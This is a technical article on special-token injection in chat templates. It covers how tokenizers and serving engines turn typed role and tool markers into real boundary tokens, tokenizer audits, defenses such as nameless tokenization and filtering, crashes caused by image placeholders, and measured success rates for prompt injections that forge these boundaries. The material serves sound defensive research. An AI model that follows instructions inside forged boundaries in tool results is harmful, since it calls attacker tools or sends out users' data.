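mistral-common has avoided this since the second version of its tokenizer, because it encodes each message separately. Meta's reference encoder for Llama 3 also writes the marker ids directly and encodes the content on its own. It uses tiktoken, which by default raises an exception when it meets marker text, but Meta's code tells it to encode such text as ordinary tokens. OpenAI's openai-harmony library, which renders conversations for gpt-oss, follows the same principle.

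| Software | What it encodes | A typed marker becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | The whole rendered conversation | A reserved token |
| vLLM 0.11.0, chat endpoint | The whole rendered conversation | A reserved token |
| llama.cpp, April 2026 | The whole rendered conversation | A reserved token, judging from the source code |
| mistral-common, from tokenizer version 2 | Each message separately | Ordinary tokens |
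| Meta's Llama 3 reference encoder | Each message separately | Ordinary tokens |
| openai-harmony | Each message separately | Ordinary tokens |

The protection therefore depends on the library as well as the model. A team might build a prototype with Meta's reference code and then move to Transformers for production. The model and the chat format stay the same, but users can now forge boundaries, and neither library warns about the change.

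### Input marking in llama.cpp

llama.cpp tries to keep render-then-tokenize without losing track of who wrote what. This is a change from its earlier approach. Its first support for Jinja templates, which arrived in *Add Jinja template support*, relied on a template engine called Minja. Minja's documentation lists fixing the "glaring Prompt injection risks" of chat templates among its non-goals.

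llama.cpp has since replaced Minja with its own engine, whose documentation names protection against injected special tokens as its first feature. As llama.cpp explains in the documentation for build 7965, the engine uses its own type of string, which stores a flag called `is_input` with the text. When a developer turns on input marking, the engine sets this flag on every string that comes from the request. The template's own text doesn't have it.

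After a template has rendered a message with forged markers, the output is a list of parts instead of a single string:

| Part | Text | `is_input` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System text from the template and the opening of the user message | false |
| 2 | Everything the user typed, forged markers included | true |
| 3 | The closing of the user message and the opening of the reply | false |

A tokenizer that received this list could convert the markers in parts 1 and 3 and treat those in part 2 as plain text.

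Templates also change strings while they run, so the engine needs rules for passing the flag on. An operation that converts a single string, such as lowercasing, keeps the flag. When a template concatenates strings, the engine keeps the parts separate, each with its own flag. When a template splits a string or joins a list into one string, the engine marks the result as input only if every source part was input.

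If a template joins a list that contains one of its own tags and a piece of user text, the engine treats the whole result as template text. A forged marker in the user text would then be read as a real boundary token. Templates that build messages by adding strings together, as llama.cpp's ChatML fallback does, don't have this problem.

The documentation gives two other caveats. Some templates build a marker from the role name, for example by putting brackets around `message['role']`. Because the role comes from the request, the engine treats that part of the marker as user text, and the marker doesn't work. Other templates add a space before the message so that the tokenizer can merge it with the first word. With input marking, the space belongs to the template and becomes a separate token, so the model gets slightly different token ids.

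#### The flags don't reach the tokenizer

In the April 2026 copy of the source code, `llama-server`, the project's web server, can't make the "informed decisions" about special tokens in chat prompts that the documentation says such applications can make. The function in llama.cpp that applies a template passes the marking option to the engine and collects the flagged parts. The next line converts them into a plain string without the flags, and the function returns only that string.

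The server's tokenizing code couldn't have used them anyway, because it applies one setting to the entire prompt. That setting, `parse_special` in llama.cpp's *server-common.cpp* (from the same copy), decides whether marker text becomes reserved tokens. The code fixes it to true for prompts with images or audio and lets the calling code choose for text prompts. But false would also turn the template's own markers into ordinary text, so a working chat server has to use true, and a marker typed in a message becomes a reserved token too.

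An operator who has read only the documentation could easily believe that llama.cpp blocks forged markers. llama.cpp changes often, and a newer build may pass on the flags that mark text as input. Connecting them will take some care, because the call that marks the messages also passes in the model's beginning and end tokens, and so seems to mark those as input too. Some templates use the end token to close each message, and those boundaries would stop working.

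Until then, an application can do the encoding itself, but it then also has to render the chat template. llama.cpp's server has an endpoint that converts text to token ids, with `parse_special` on by default, and a developer can turn it off for untrusted text. The completion endpoint accepts a list of ids. It also accepts lists that mix ids with strings, but it applies the same `parse_special` value to every string, so the untrusted text has to arrive as ids. vLLM also accepts ids, which is how Zhan and colleagues controlled the encoding in their experiments.

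### Why the usual option misses tool markers

The standard advice for Hugging Face tokenizers is to turn on `split_special_tokens`, which makes the tokenizer split the text of special tokens into ordinary tokens. The option is still off by default, two years after the Karpathy post that Willison quoted.

The option applies to a whole call, as `parse_special` does in llama.cpp, so switching it on for a rendered conversation would also break up the markers that the template added. Developers have to encode the untrusted text in a separate call and join the results.

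Even then, the option covers only tokens that the tokenizer's configuration flags as special. The table of added tokens can also contain reserved tokens without this flag, and the tokenizer converts those when they appear in the text, whether or not the option is on.

Most of the unflagged tokens are ones that agents depend on. In Qwen2.5, the tags around a tool result were ordinary text. Qwen3-8B gives each of these tags its own token id, as it does the tags around tool calls and reasoning, but Qwen's configuration doesn't declare any of the six special. If a web page returned by a tool contains the tag that closes a tool result and then the tag that opens one, the model will receive what look like two genuine results, even if the developer has turned on the recommended option.

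The model's makers probably left the flag off for a practical reason. Software often removes special tokens when it converts a model's reply to text, but a serving engine needs the tool-call tags to find the calls. llama.cpp's source code, for example, lists the tokens that must stay in the output for each format. The flag thus affects both the safety of incoming text and the readability of outgoing text, and a developer who sets it on every reserved token may break tool calling.

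### How many tokenizers are affected

In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (September 2026) tested how common this is. They started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and discarded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers needed custom code to load, leaving 256.

For each model, they rendered test conversations and noted which reserved ids the template added. They then put the text of these tokens into a user message alone, in a sentence, repeated, surrounded by spaces or line breaks, and in different Unicode forms (alternative ways of storing similar characters). They counted a tokenizer as forgeable if it produced one of those ids from any of these strings. They tested both the plain tokenizer and the Transformers function that applies the template, then repeated the tests with `split_special_tokens` on.

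All 256 tokenizers were forgeable by default, and all but one (99.6%) were also forgeable through the template function. With the option on, 145 (56.6%) were still forgeable. The table gives the results by family, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Family | Tokenizers tested | Still forgeable with the option on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 50 (84.7%) |
| Nvidia | 11 | 9 (81.8%) |
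| DeepSeek | 18 | 13 (72.2%) |
| IBM | 6 | 3 (50.0%) |
| AllenAI | 4 | 1 (25.0%) |
| Microsoft | 10 | 2 (20.0%) |
| Meta | 8 | 0 |
| Google | 5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 132 | 67 (50.8%) |

The missing flag explains nearly all of the failures. Yang and colleagues found at least one unflagged reserved token in 56.2% of the models, about one model fewer than remained forgeable. The five models they examined more closely show the same pattern. Qwen3.8-27B's template writes eight reserved tokens, six of which lack the flag. The templates for Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3 and gpt-oss each write between four and thirteen, all flagged.

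Yang and colleagues conclude that "every widely deployed chat tokenizer" lets attackers create boundary tokens by typing their markers, but their audit doesn't support a claim that broad. They tested the Hugging Face versions of the tokenizers. In those versions, typed markers for Meta's and OpenAI's models become boundary tokens 100% of the time by default, but both companies have also published their own encoders that keep typed markers as ordinary text. The audit also leaves out 24 tokenizers that they couldn't load.

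An attacker doesn't always need an exact copy of a marker. The team generated 16,415 altered versions of marker text by changing case, adding spaces or invisible characters, or using different Unicode forms. By default, 27.3% of these put a reserved id into the input. With the option on, 5.1% still did, and 18.3% did for Qwen3.8-27B.

#### Why a second census has different totals

Zhan and colleagues carried out a similar census of Hugging Face models in the same month. They reported that 33 of 67 tokenizer configurations, covering 255 of 400 models, leave tool-protocol tokens outside the option's reach. (That 255 is so close to the 256 in the other study is a coincidence.)

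Yang and colleagues started with 400 models and removed the unsuitable ones. Zhan and colleagues went down the list of downloads until they had 400 suitable models, so their sample includes more of the less popular ones. Zhan and colleagues then grouped models whose tokenizers behave identically. The 400 models have only 67 distinct configurations because people who fine-tune a model usually keep its tokenizer.

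The two teams also counted different tokens. Yang's team counted any reserved token that the template writes, while Zhan's team counted only tokens for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. To check that a token was reachable, Zhan's team put its text into a message and compared the rendered prompt with one rendered without that text. They excluded any token that the template would have written in the test prompt anyway. An attacker could still use an excluded token to add a boundary in the wrong place, so their count is a lower bound.

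The share of affected models is 57% in one study and 64% in the other, while the share of affected configurations is 49%. Each affected configuration covers almost eight models on average, compared with about four for the rest. The per-model figures are more relevant to someone about to download a popular model.

In the second census, affected configurations leave between 1 and 19 tool-protocol tokens uncovered, with a median of 4. DeepSeek-V3.1 leaves 13 uncovered, GLM-4.5 leaves 10, and Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss leave none. Only four of the 400 models leave a role marker uncovered. So with the option on, an attacker can often forge the end of a tool result or a piece of reasoning, but can rarely start a new system or user message.

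### An encoder that can't produce boundaries

Yang and colleagues propose removing the connection between marker text and reserved ids. Let *C* be the set of reserved ids that the template writes, and *E*(*t*) the ids that an encoder produces for a text *t*. Attackers can't forge a boundary if no text produces a reserved id, that is, if *E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every text *t*. An ordinary tokenizer fails this condition when *t* is the marker itself.

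They call their method nameless tokenization, because the reserved tokens keep their ids but no longer have a text form that the encoder recognises. It works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the tokenizer, empty its table of added tokens, and remove the step that adds beginning and end tokens automatically. This copy has the same vocabulary and the same subword model, but nothing in it connects marker text to a reserved id.
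2. Render the chat template with a placeholder where each message would go.
3. Cut the rendered string at the markers. The user's text isn't in the string yet, so these markers must have come from the template. Replace each with its reserved id.
4. Put the messages back and encode all the text between two reserved ids in one piece, using the copy from step 1.

For the forged arithmetic question, step 3 finds only the markers that open and close the user message and the one that opens the reply. Step 4 restores the user's own markers, and the encoder breaks them into ordinary tokens because it has no entry for them. The model still receives every character the user typed.

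Step 4 encodes each stretch in one piece, which avoids the problem with spaces that llama.cpp describes. If the template puts a space before a message, the subword model receives the space and the first word together and can merge them as usual. Cutting the finished output also works with templates that build their markers from role names, while input marking breaks those templates.

For five models from different families, the method produced the same token ids as standard tokenization on every prompt without an attack. Average accuracy on three ordinary language tasks was 88.9% with the method and 89.1% without it. The team attributes the difference to gpt-oss-20b, which doesn't always give the same answer to the same input. None of the 16,415 altered markers produced a reserved id, though the method's construction already guarantees this.

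#### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee holds only if the table is the only way to reach a reserved id. This is true of most tokenizers, but Zhan and colleagues found an exception in Kimi-K2, where five tool-protocol ids are part of the base vocabulary. Emptying the table isn't enough there, because the subword model could still produce those ids.

The encoder for this case considers every way of dividing the text into vocabulary entries, discards those that use a reserved id, and chooses the shortest remaining division. At least one always remains because the vocabulary contains all 256 bytes, so any text can be spelled out byte by byte. On Kimi-K2, this excluded all five ids and preserved the text exactly.

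Nameless tokenization also treats all text outside the placeholders as trusted, and Yang and colleagues describe placeholders only for messages. If an application accepts role names from outside or includes third-party tool descriptions, a marker in either would seem to come from the template. These fields need placeholders too, or a separate check.

A template that inspects messages may also behave differently, because it receives only the placeholder. For example, OpenAI's harmony templates check message text for channel markers, and that check would never match. This could sometimes help, since a trigger phrase wouldn't reach a backdoored template of the kind that Fogel and colleagues built. The tests used short conversations with one system message and one user message, so they provide little evidence about templates that edit earlier turns.

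No tokenizer can stop callers who send token ids directly from sending reserved ones. The method also has no effect on injections in plain language, and a model may still follow forged markers that arrive as ordinary text.

#### Shortcuts that fail silently

Zhan and colleagues describe a similar encoder, which they call source-aware. The serving software labels the untrusted parts of a prompt and encodes them with a copy of the tokenizer that doesn't look for added tokens. It encodes the trusted parts normally. Encoding the parts separately can make a prompt longer, because the subword model can't merge text across their edges. In a check of 120 prompts on each of two models, ordinary prompts grew by at most one token.

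A simpler way to build such an encoder is to rely on `split_special_tokens`, but this option leaves tokens not flagged as special intact and raises no error. A developer who tests it with a role marker will see it work and may never try a tool tag, which can be unflagged.

The second is to skip the search for added tokens by calling the subword model directly. This also skips the steps that prepare the text, so spaces at the start disappear, some accented letters lose their accents, and an emoji produces no tokens. Marker text is plain ASCII, so a test that uses only markers will pass even though the encoder damages messages that are in French or contain emoji. A useful test needs a tool tag and an emoji as well as a role marker, and it must check the ids rather than the decoded text.

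When done properly, the change has little effect on normal traffic. Zhan and colleagues ran their encoder on 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo and 17 from InjecAgent, another benchmark for attacks on agents, and no tokens changed. On 57 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, agents completed 69.0% with the encoder and 64.9% without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more, so the encoder could still slightly lower the completion rate.

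### What it costs to filter markers out

An application that can't change its tokenizer can change the text instead. It can strip markers out, mask them with a placeholder, or escape them by replacing their characters with similar-looking ones. In tests by Yang and colleagues, these filters blocked all 16,415 altered markers. A filter doesn't need access to token ids, so it also works in front of a serving engine that someone else runs.

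However, a filter has to list every marker, including the tool tags that lack the special flag, and someone has to update the list when the model changes. If the filter deletes markers but searches only once, an attacker can use an old trick from web security and put one marker inside another, so that deleting the inner one joins the two halves of the outer one. The altered markers in the study don't seem to include this trick. A tokenizer would also undo escaping if it converted similar-looking characters back to their standard forms before searching for markers.

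The other drawback is that the model no longer receives what the user wrote. To measure this, Yang and colleagues built a 200-item test called a delimiter fidelity probe. Each item contains a short block of text that includes some of the model's own markers, such as a log entry that quotes a chat prompt. The model has to copy the block exactly, name the first marker, count the markers, or rewrite the block with "REDACTED" in place of each marker. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five models.

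| Treatment | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Strip | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Mask | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Escape | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

The undefended models scored only 8.5%, even though their input contained every marker. Yang and colleagues explain that a model copying a marker produces the reserved token, which ends the reply. The default therefore causes problems even without an attack. If a developer asks a model to explain a chat template, the model may stop mid-sentence, and the cause won't be obvious from the text.

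Stripping is worse still, because it removes the markers before the question reaches the model. Zhan and colleagues add that stripping can't be reversed, since a message that contained a marker can look the same afterwards as one that didn't. Masking and escaping leave something in the marker's place, which is enough for counting markers but not for copying them. Masking and escaping slightly outperform nameless tokenization at redaction, perhaps because a masked marker is already partly redacted.

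The models scored much higher overall with nameless tokenization, at 59.9%, but they scored only 42.8% on counting, which shows that these blocks were difficult even when the models could read all of the text.

Every text in the probe contains markers, so it measures the damage when markers occur, not how often they occur. The 562 tool outputs that Zhan and colleagues checked contained none. A shop's chatbot could probably filter customers' messages for years without anyone noticing, but a coding assistant that filters the template files it reads would corrupt some of them every day.

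## What happens when input breaks the format

A customer who pastes a chat marker into a message may get an error, get an ordinary reply or crash the server, depending on the software. Messages in the wrong order, or a placeholder for an image that nobody attached, can have the same results. Software responds to malformed input in five main ways.

| Response | Example | What the caller sees |
|---|---|---|
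| Reject | tiktoken, by default, when text contains a special token | An exception |
| Encode as plain text | mistral-common, from the second version of its tokenizer | An ordinary reply |
| Repair silently | Anthropic's old Text Completions API, when a space follows the last label | An ordinary reply |
| Pass through | Transformers, when a message contains a marker | Usually an ordinary reply |
| Crash | vLLM before version 0.20.0, when text contains an image placeholder but the request has no image | A server error, sometimes an outage |

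One message can trigger several of these responses. An application might count a message's tokens with tiktoken, which raises an exception if the text contains a marker. If the developer turns that check off, the message goes on to a serving engine, which may convert the marker into a real boundary.

### Rejecting marker text

tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, has two settings for text that matches a special token. `allowed_special` lists the tokens that it may convert to reserved ids, and is empty by default. `disallowed_special` lists the tokens that cause an exception. Its default is "all", meaning every special token that the developer hasn't allowed. tiktoken searches the text for these tokens before encoding it and raises an exception if it finds one. If a token is on neither list, its text becomes ordinary tokens.

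The check covers only the special tokens of the encoding in use. A message can therefore pass it and still contain another model's markers.

The exception's message suggests three ways to continue, as samcarmen, in *Add allowed and disallowed special arguments to BaseOpenAI*, a change to LangChain, shows by quoting it:

| Suggested change | What the marker text becomes |
|---|---|
| Add the token to `allowed_special` | One reserved id |
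| Take the token out of `disallowed_special` | Ordinary tokens |
| Make `disallowed_special` empty | Ordinary tokens, for every special token |

If the ids go to a model, the change in the top row is the dangerous one, because anyone who types the marker creates a real boundary. It also comes first in the message, so a developer in a hurry is most likely to choose it.

Meta's reference code for Llama 2 also checks message text. It searches for the four INST and SYS tags and flags a conversation as unsafe if any message contains one.

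When a message contains forged tags, Meta's code flags the request but still builds the prompt with the tags included and runs the model on it. It then replaces the model's reply with "Error: special tags are not allowed as part of the prompt."

The error arrives as the text of an assistant message, so an application that doesn't check for that exact sentence will show it to the customer and save it as the model's reply. If the caller also asked for token probabilities, the code returns the real reply's tokens alongside the error, even though it withholds the reply's text. Because the check covers the entire history, a single pasted tag blocks every later turn until the application removes the message containing it. A tag in the developer's own system message has the same effect.

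### Checking the order of messages

The same Llama 2 code checks roles separately. It first merges any system message into the first user message. The messages must then alternate between user and assistant, starting and ending with the user. If they don't, an assertion (a test that halts the program when it fails) stops the call before the model runs.

When Meta's code processes several conversations together, it stops the whole batch if any conversation has its roles out of order. If a conversation contains forged tags, only that conversation goes without a reply. The code is therefore stricter about misordered roles, which are usually a bug, than about forged tags, which may be an attack.

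Many chat templates contain a similar test. The template checks whether each message's role is the one expected at its position and, if not, calls a function that stops rendering with an error. This kind of test caused the Gemma 3 failure that henrywang0314 reported, and it's also why the Qwen 3.5 template rejects a system message that isn't first.

These order checks don't protect against a forged boundary. A list with one user message is in a valid order, whatever markers the message contains. Any system message forged this way exists only after rendering or tokenization, when the check has already run.

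Anthropic's old Text Completions API checked the finished text, but this didn't help much either. According to Anthropic's *Legacy API*, the string had to start with a "Human" turn, end with an "Assistant" turn and stay under a length limit. The API repaired some small mistakes before checking these conditions. The table shows how it treated various prompts. The last row follows from the published conditions and isn't one of Anthropic's examples.

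| Prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| No labels at all | Error |
| Starts with an "Assistant" turn | Error |
| Ends with a "Human" turn | Error |
| One line break before the last "Assistant" label, where the format needs two | Error |
| No line breaks before the first "Human" label | Silent repair |
| A space after the last "Assistant" label | Silent repair |
| A complete forged exchange within the customer's text | Meets every listed condition |

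The forged exchange passes because it adds turns only between the first and last labels, which the application still writes. The turns also alternate correctly if the customer types one assistant turn followed by one human turn. Anthropic warned developers not to rely on the repairs, which might change.

Order checks still help developers find mistakes in their applications. In GitLab's *Conform to Anthropic prompt format conditions*, developers traced API errors to their own code for shortening long conversations. It sometimes cut the history between a question and its answer, so the prompt began with an assistant turn. They changed the code to start from a human message. If the API had silently dropped or relabelled the stray turn, GitLab might not have found the bug.

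The person who sees the error can't always fix it, though. A user of Discourse, forum software with an AI bot, switched from Claude 4.5 to Claude 4.6 and got an error that the conversation had to end with a user message, because Anthropic had withdrawn prefilling for that model. A programmer could easily understand the cause from the message, but the user had only changed a model name and asked what it meant.

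### When ordinary text sets off the check

Rejecting input because it contains chat-format markers also blocks legitimate text, since these markers appear in documentation, log files, source code and articles about language models.

The LangChain change came from such a case. A chain that answered questions from stored documents stopped when tiktoken encountered the text of an end-of-prompt token. The exception arose in `get_num_tokens`, which encodes a text to count its tokens and then discards the ids. The exception protected nothing, because OpenAI's servers would encode the original text again for the model.

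samcarmen's change lets developers pass their own values for both of tiktoken's settings, but keeps the strict defaults. Developers therefore still had to run into the error before learning that they could turn it off. The change also covers only two LangChain classes, `BaseOpenAI` and `OpenAIChat`, while the code that broke in the example used a third, `ChatOpenAI`.

In July 2026, LangChain's *from tiktoken encoder*, a reference page for a tool that splits documents into chunks by token count, still listed "all" as the default for `disallowed_special`. With that default, a job that indexes thousands of documents can fail because one of them quotes a special token.

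#### Counting tokens and preparing input

Counting tokens and preparing a model's input both call the same function, but they need different settings.

An empty `disallowed_special` works well for checking whether a text fits within a token limit, because an approximate count is usually enough and no model receives the ids. With this setting, tiktoken counts a typed marker as several ordinary tokens. If the provider converts the marker to one reserved id instead, the count is a few tokens too high, which does no harm.

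The token ids must be correct in the model's actual input, and as with llama.cpp's `parse_special`, no single setting can be correct for a whole rendered prompt. Meta's Llama 3 encoder encodes message content separately and turns the exception off for it. PyTorch's torchtune 0.4, a library for fine-tuning models, also sets both of tiktoken's arguments at this step, so the defaults don't apply.

A helper function that counts tokens in rendered prompts causes trouble when a team also uses it to encode customers' messages for a self-hosted model. To count exactly, the helper has to allow all special tokens, because each of the template's markers is a single token. When it encodes a message with the same setting, every marker the customer typed becomes a boundary. The code raises no error, and the token counts still look right.

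#### Coding assistants

Coding assistants are especially likely to encounter markers in ordinary work. In *Disallowed special token found*, a post on the forum of Sourcegraph, which makes a coding assistant, krzysztop described a repository for learning about language models. The assistant refused to use the repository's files as context because they contained ChatML's opening marker. A reply explained that the refusal was a deliberate guardrail against prompt injection and that users couldn't change it.

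Someone in the thread suggested removing the markers or escaping them, as web pages do with HTML. The assistant could then have read the files, but their text would have been altered, which Yang and colleagues found so damaging to tasks about markers. Encoding the files as ordinary tokens would have preserved the text and the boundary, provided Sourcegraph controlled the encoding.

In another case, users turned off a check that was working correctly. The GitHub issue *Error* describes a fresh installation of Continue, a VS Code coding extension, that returned Llama 2's message about special tags on every request. The user couldn't find any tags in the settings, and a commenter worked out that Continue was generating them.

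The error probably arose because Continue had already put the conversation into Llama 2's format and the server was about to do so again. The model would then have received two sets of tags, one inside the other. The commenter's fix was to replace a line of code, presumably the list of forbidden tags, with an empty array. This removed the error, but also removed the protection against tags typed by users and left the double formatting in place. An error message that named the tag and the message containing it might have led to a better fix.

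### Special tokens that crash the server

Passing a marker through usually affects only the model's input. Some reserved tokens also trigger actions in the serving engine, and if a user can type one of those, the engine may fail.

Models that read images and video need to know where each one belongs in the text. The engine marks the place with reserved placeholder tokens and later fills them with data from the attached file. vLLM used to handle Qwen2.5-VL, a model of this kind, in three steps:

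1. It counted the placeholders among the token ids.
2. For each placeholder, it looked up the dimensions of the matching image or video in a list made from the attachments.
3. It used the dimensions to calculate positions for the tokens.

A user could stop the engine with a single chat message by typing a placeholder without attaching anything. The tokenizer converted the text to the reserved token, so the program counted one placeholder but its list of attachments was empty. Looking up the missing attachment then raised an exception that nothing in the program caught.

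Ding, Xu and colleagues, in *Token Injection*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe in 2025, presented this and two similar failures.

| Engine | Model | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | An unhandled exception; one request stopped the engine |
| TensorRT-LLM | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | The first request left the engine's internal state corrupted, and the second crashed the process running on the GPU |
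| Ollama | Gemma 3 | An access to memory outside the permitted range; one request crashed the engine |

The Ollama failure is the most worrying type, because memory errors can sometimes let an attacker do more than cause a crash. The talk raised this possibility for all of these faults but didn't demonstrate it.

The abstract of the Black Hat talk *Token Injection* (2025) also reports confirmed effects on SGLang, Hugging Face's TGI, and Apple's MLX, a framework for running models on Apple chips. The hosted platforms it lists include Google Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry, NVIDIA NIM, Meta AI and OpenRouter. In some systems only the attacker's session failed, but in others the entire engine crashed, which is serious if one instance serves hundreds of customers.

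The speakers called the problem "universal", which seems too strong. All three of their detailed cases used image or video placeholders and a model that accepts such input, so the cases don't show that an ordinary text model would crash.

The team also built an automated testing tool to look for ways to read or change other users' conversations, and it found none. Because the tool had no access to the engines' source code, this result is fairly weak evidence that no such flaw exists, and the speakers saw it as a reason for more research.

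#### Fixes and advisories

The team reported the failures in July and August 2025. By the time of the talk, the responses were as follows:

| Response | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Fixed | vLLM, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| Not a vulnerability | MLX |
| Affects only the sender | Meta |
| None | SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face TGI, Ollama |

NVIDIA effectively appears twice because it also develops TensorRT-LLM. Meta's answer is reasonable if each user's session is isolated from the others, but it would be wrong for a shared engine.

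The "fixed" label beside vLLM was premature or covered only part of the problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), published the following May, lists versions from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0 as affected, so an operator who had updated after the talk could have stayed exposed for months. GCVE's *GHSA-hpv8-x276-m59f*, a copy of vLLM's advisory, credits Ding and Xu and adds that in some deployments the failed worker doesn't restart automatically, which reduces capacity until someone restarts it by hand.

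OSV rates the flaw at 6.5 out of 10. The rating assumes the attacker already has basic access to the server, although the description says an attack needs no authentication. Without that assumption, the score would be 7.5. The higher score is probably the better guide for operators of a public chat page, because anyone who can send a message can reach the flaw.

OSV classifies the flaw as a failure to validate an array index. That describes the crash accurately but leaves out the earlier step in which typed text became a reserved token. Fixing only the lookup would stop the outage but still let users forge role markers.

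vLLM did check for the opposite mistake. In a forum question, *Qwen 2.5 Image inference error*, a developer had attached an image but left out the placeholder. vLLM rejected the request with a message that gave both counts, one image and no placeholders, and suggested applying the chat template. Developers make that mistake all the time, whereas a placeholder without an image is mostly something an attacker would send, which may be why only one of the two had a clear error.

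Ding and colleagues recommend sanitising special tokens. They note that Hugging Face tokenizers already have a protective option, apparently `split_special_tokens`, but estimate that about 0% of open models turn it on. They also say the serving engine won't start with it on, which is plausible because the option would also split the template's own placeholders. A filter made only for role markers would miss this attack too, because it uses image placeholders, which aren't role markers.

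### Malformed replies

A model's reply can break the format too. A model that uses the harmony format, for instance, can leave out a marker or put it in the wrong place. After one message ends, the next token has to be the one that opens a message, and OpenAI's openai-harmony library raises an error if it isn't.

When the parser raises an error, the application has no parsed answer, even if the model wrote a good one. If the application catches the error and shows the raw text, users may see reasoning they shouldn't, because the parser hasn't separated the text into channels. Asking the model again is safer, as long as the application hasn't already carried out a tool call from the failed reply.

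Such an error doesn't necessarily mean that the model malfunctioned. A user could plausibly cause one innocently by asking a harmony model to explain its own chat format, if the model copies a marker as a real reserved token.

### Whether anyone logs the attempt

A search of published code and documentation found no clear example of an integration library or serving engine that records a forged marker as a security event. Companies that host models may well keep such records privately.

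The existing errors are poorly suited to detecting attempts to forge boundaries. tiktoken raises a `ValueError`, Python's general exception for unsuitable values, so a monitoring program has to read the message text to recognise the cause. Llama 2's code puts its error in the reply. The vLLM crash reached the caller as a 500 (internal server) error, which looks like any other fault. Software that encodes markers as ordinary text handles the attack best but leaves no trace of it, so an operator can't tell how often users try to forge boundaries, if they do.

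An application could fill this gap without rejecting anything. Before encoding, it could search untrusted text for the model's reserved tokens, log each marker with the message's role, and then encode the text as ordinary tokens. The log might have few enough entries to be useful in many applications, since Zhan and colleagues found no markers in the ordinary tool outputs they checked. In a coding assistant, though, most entries would come from people like krzysztop, who were only trying to read their own files.

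## How much correct encoding protects the model

When a library encodes a typed marker as ordinary tokens, the model still receives text that looks like a boundary. Studies from 2025 and 2026 estimated that this encoding lowers attack success rates by anywhere from almost nothing to 66 percentage points. The estimates vary partly because the studies used different kinds of message for the forged boundaries and tried to make the models do different things.

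### Injections shaped like a chat format

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) showed that an injection is much more effective when it uses markers copied from the target model's chat template. It tested malicious instructions in tool results, either as plain text or between these markers, which made the text seem to come from the system and the user.

Chang and colleagues used two benchmarks. InjecAgent tests whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading one poisoned tool result, while AgentDojo runs complete tasks and checks whether the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Across six open-weight models, adding the markers to the injected instructions raised the average attack success rate from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent and from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo. The increase varied a lot between models. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed almost none of the instructions without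 markers but 57.3% of those with them, whereas Grok-2's rate rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. The researchers think this is because Grok-2's chat format separates the roles only lightly.

Markers borrowed from an open-weight model also worked on three closed ones, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the most effective set, the average attack success rate on InjecAgent rose from 4.4% to 29.6%. The hosted services probably didn't convert the borrowed markers into reserved tokens, so text that only looks like a role boundary seems to have some effect on these models.

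Adding markers changes both the visible text and the token ids, so these results can't show which matters more. The appendix of *ChatInject* describes a further test that rewrote the markers in similar-looking Unicode characters. The attack success rate on Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, which suggests the ids matter, but this test changed the text too.

### The same text with different ids

Zhan and colleagues separated the two by keeping the text fixed and changing only the token ids. Their forged text closed the tool result, started a system message with the attacker's instruction, and then started a new user message. They counted an attack as successful if the model's next reply called the attacker's tool.

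They compared three ways of encoding each tool result, all of which decode to exactly the same characters:

| Condition | Forged markers | Other text in the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Reserved ids | Encoded normally |
| Split | Ordinary tokens | Encoded normally |
| Matched | Reserved ids | Some ordinary words broken into extra pieces |

The Matched condition is a control. Splitting the markers removes the reserved ids, but it also adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and an unusual token sequence can change a model's behaviour by itself. Matched adds the same number of tokens somewhere else. The difference between Matched and Split, which the team calls the identity gap, therefore measures what the reserved ids are worth to the attacker:

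Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

ASR is the attack success rate. The team ran 400 cases of each of InjecAgent's two attack types. In direct harm attacks, the attacker tries to get the agent to call a harmful tool, and in data stealing attacks, they try to get it to send out the user's data. The table also includes a version that replaces the markers with plain labels such as "System:". The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates, so some don't exactly match the difference between the rates shown.

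| Model | Attack | Matched | Split | Plain labels | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
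| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 |

The extra tokens alone made almost no difference, since Matched stayed within 1.7 points of Reserved everywhere. On three of the four model families, the reserved ids accounted for most of the attack's success. On Llama 3.1 and Seed-OSS, the split markers did worse than plain labels.

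#### Why Qwen3 is different

On Qwen3-8B, most of the split markers' effect came from their text. Capitalising the first letter of each marker, which left the number of tokens unchanged, reduced success on direct harm by 39 points on that model. The same edit changed success by less than 10 points on every other model, including the larger Qwen3-32B.

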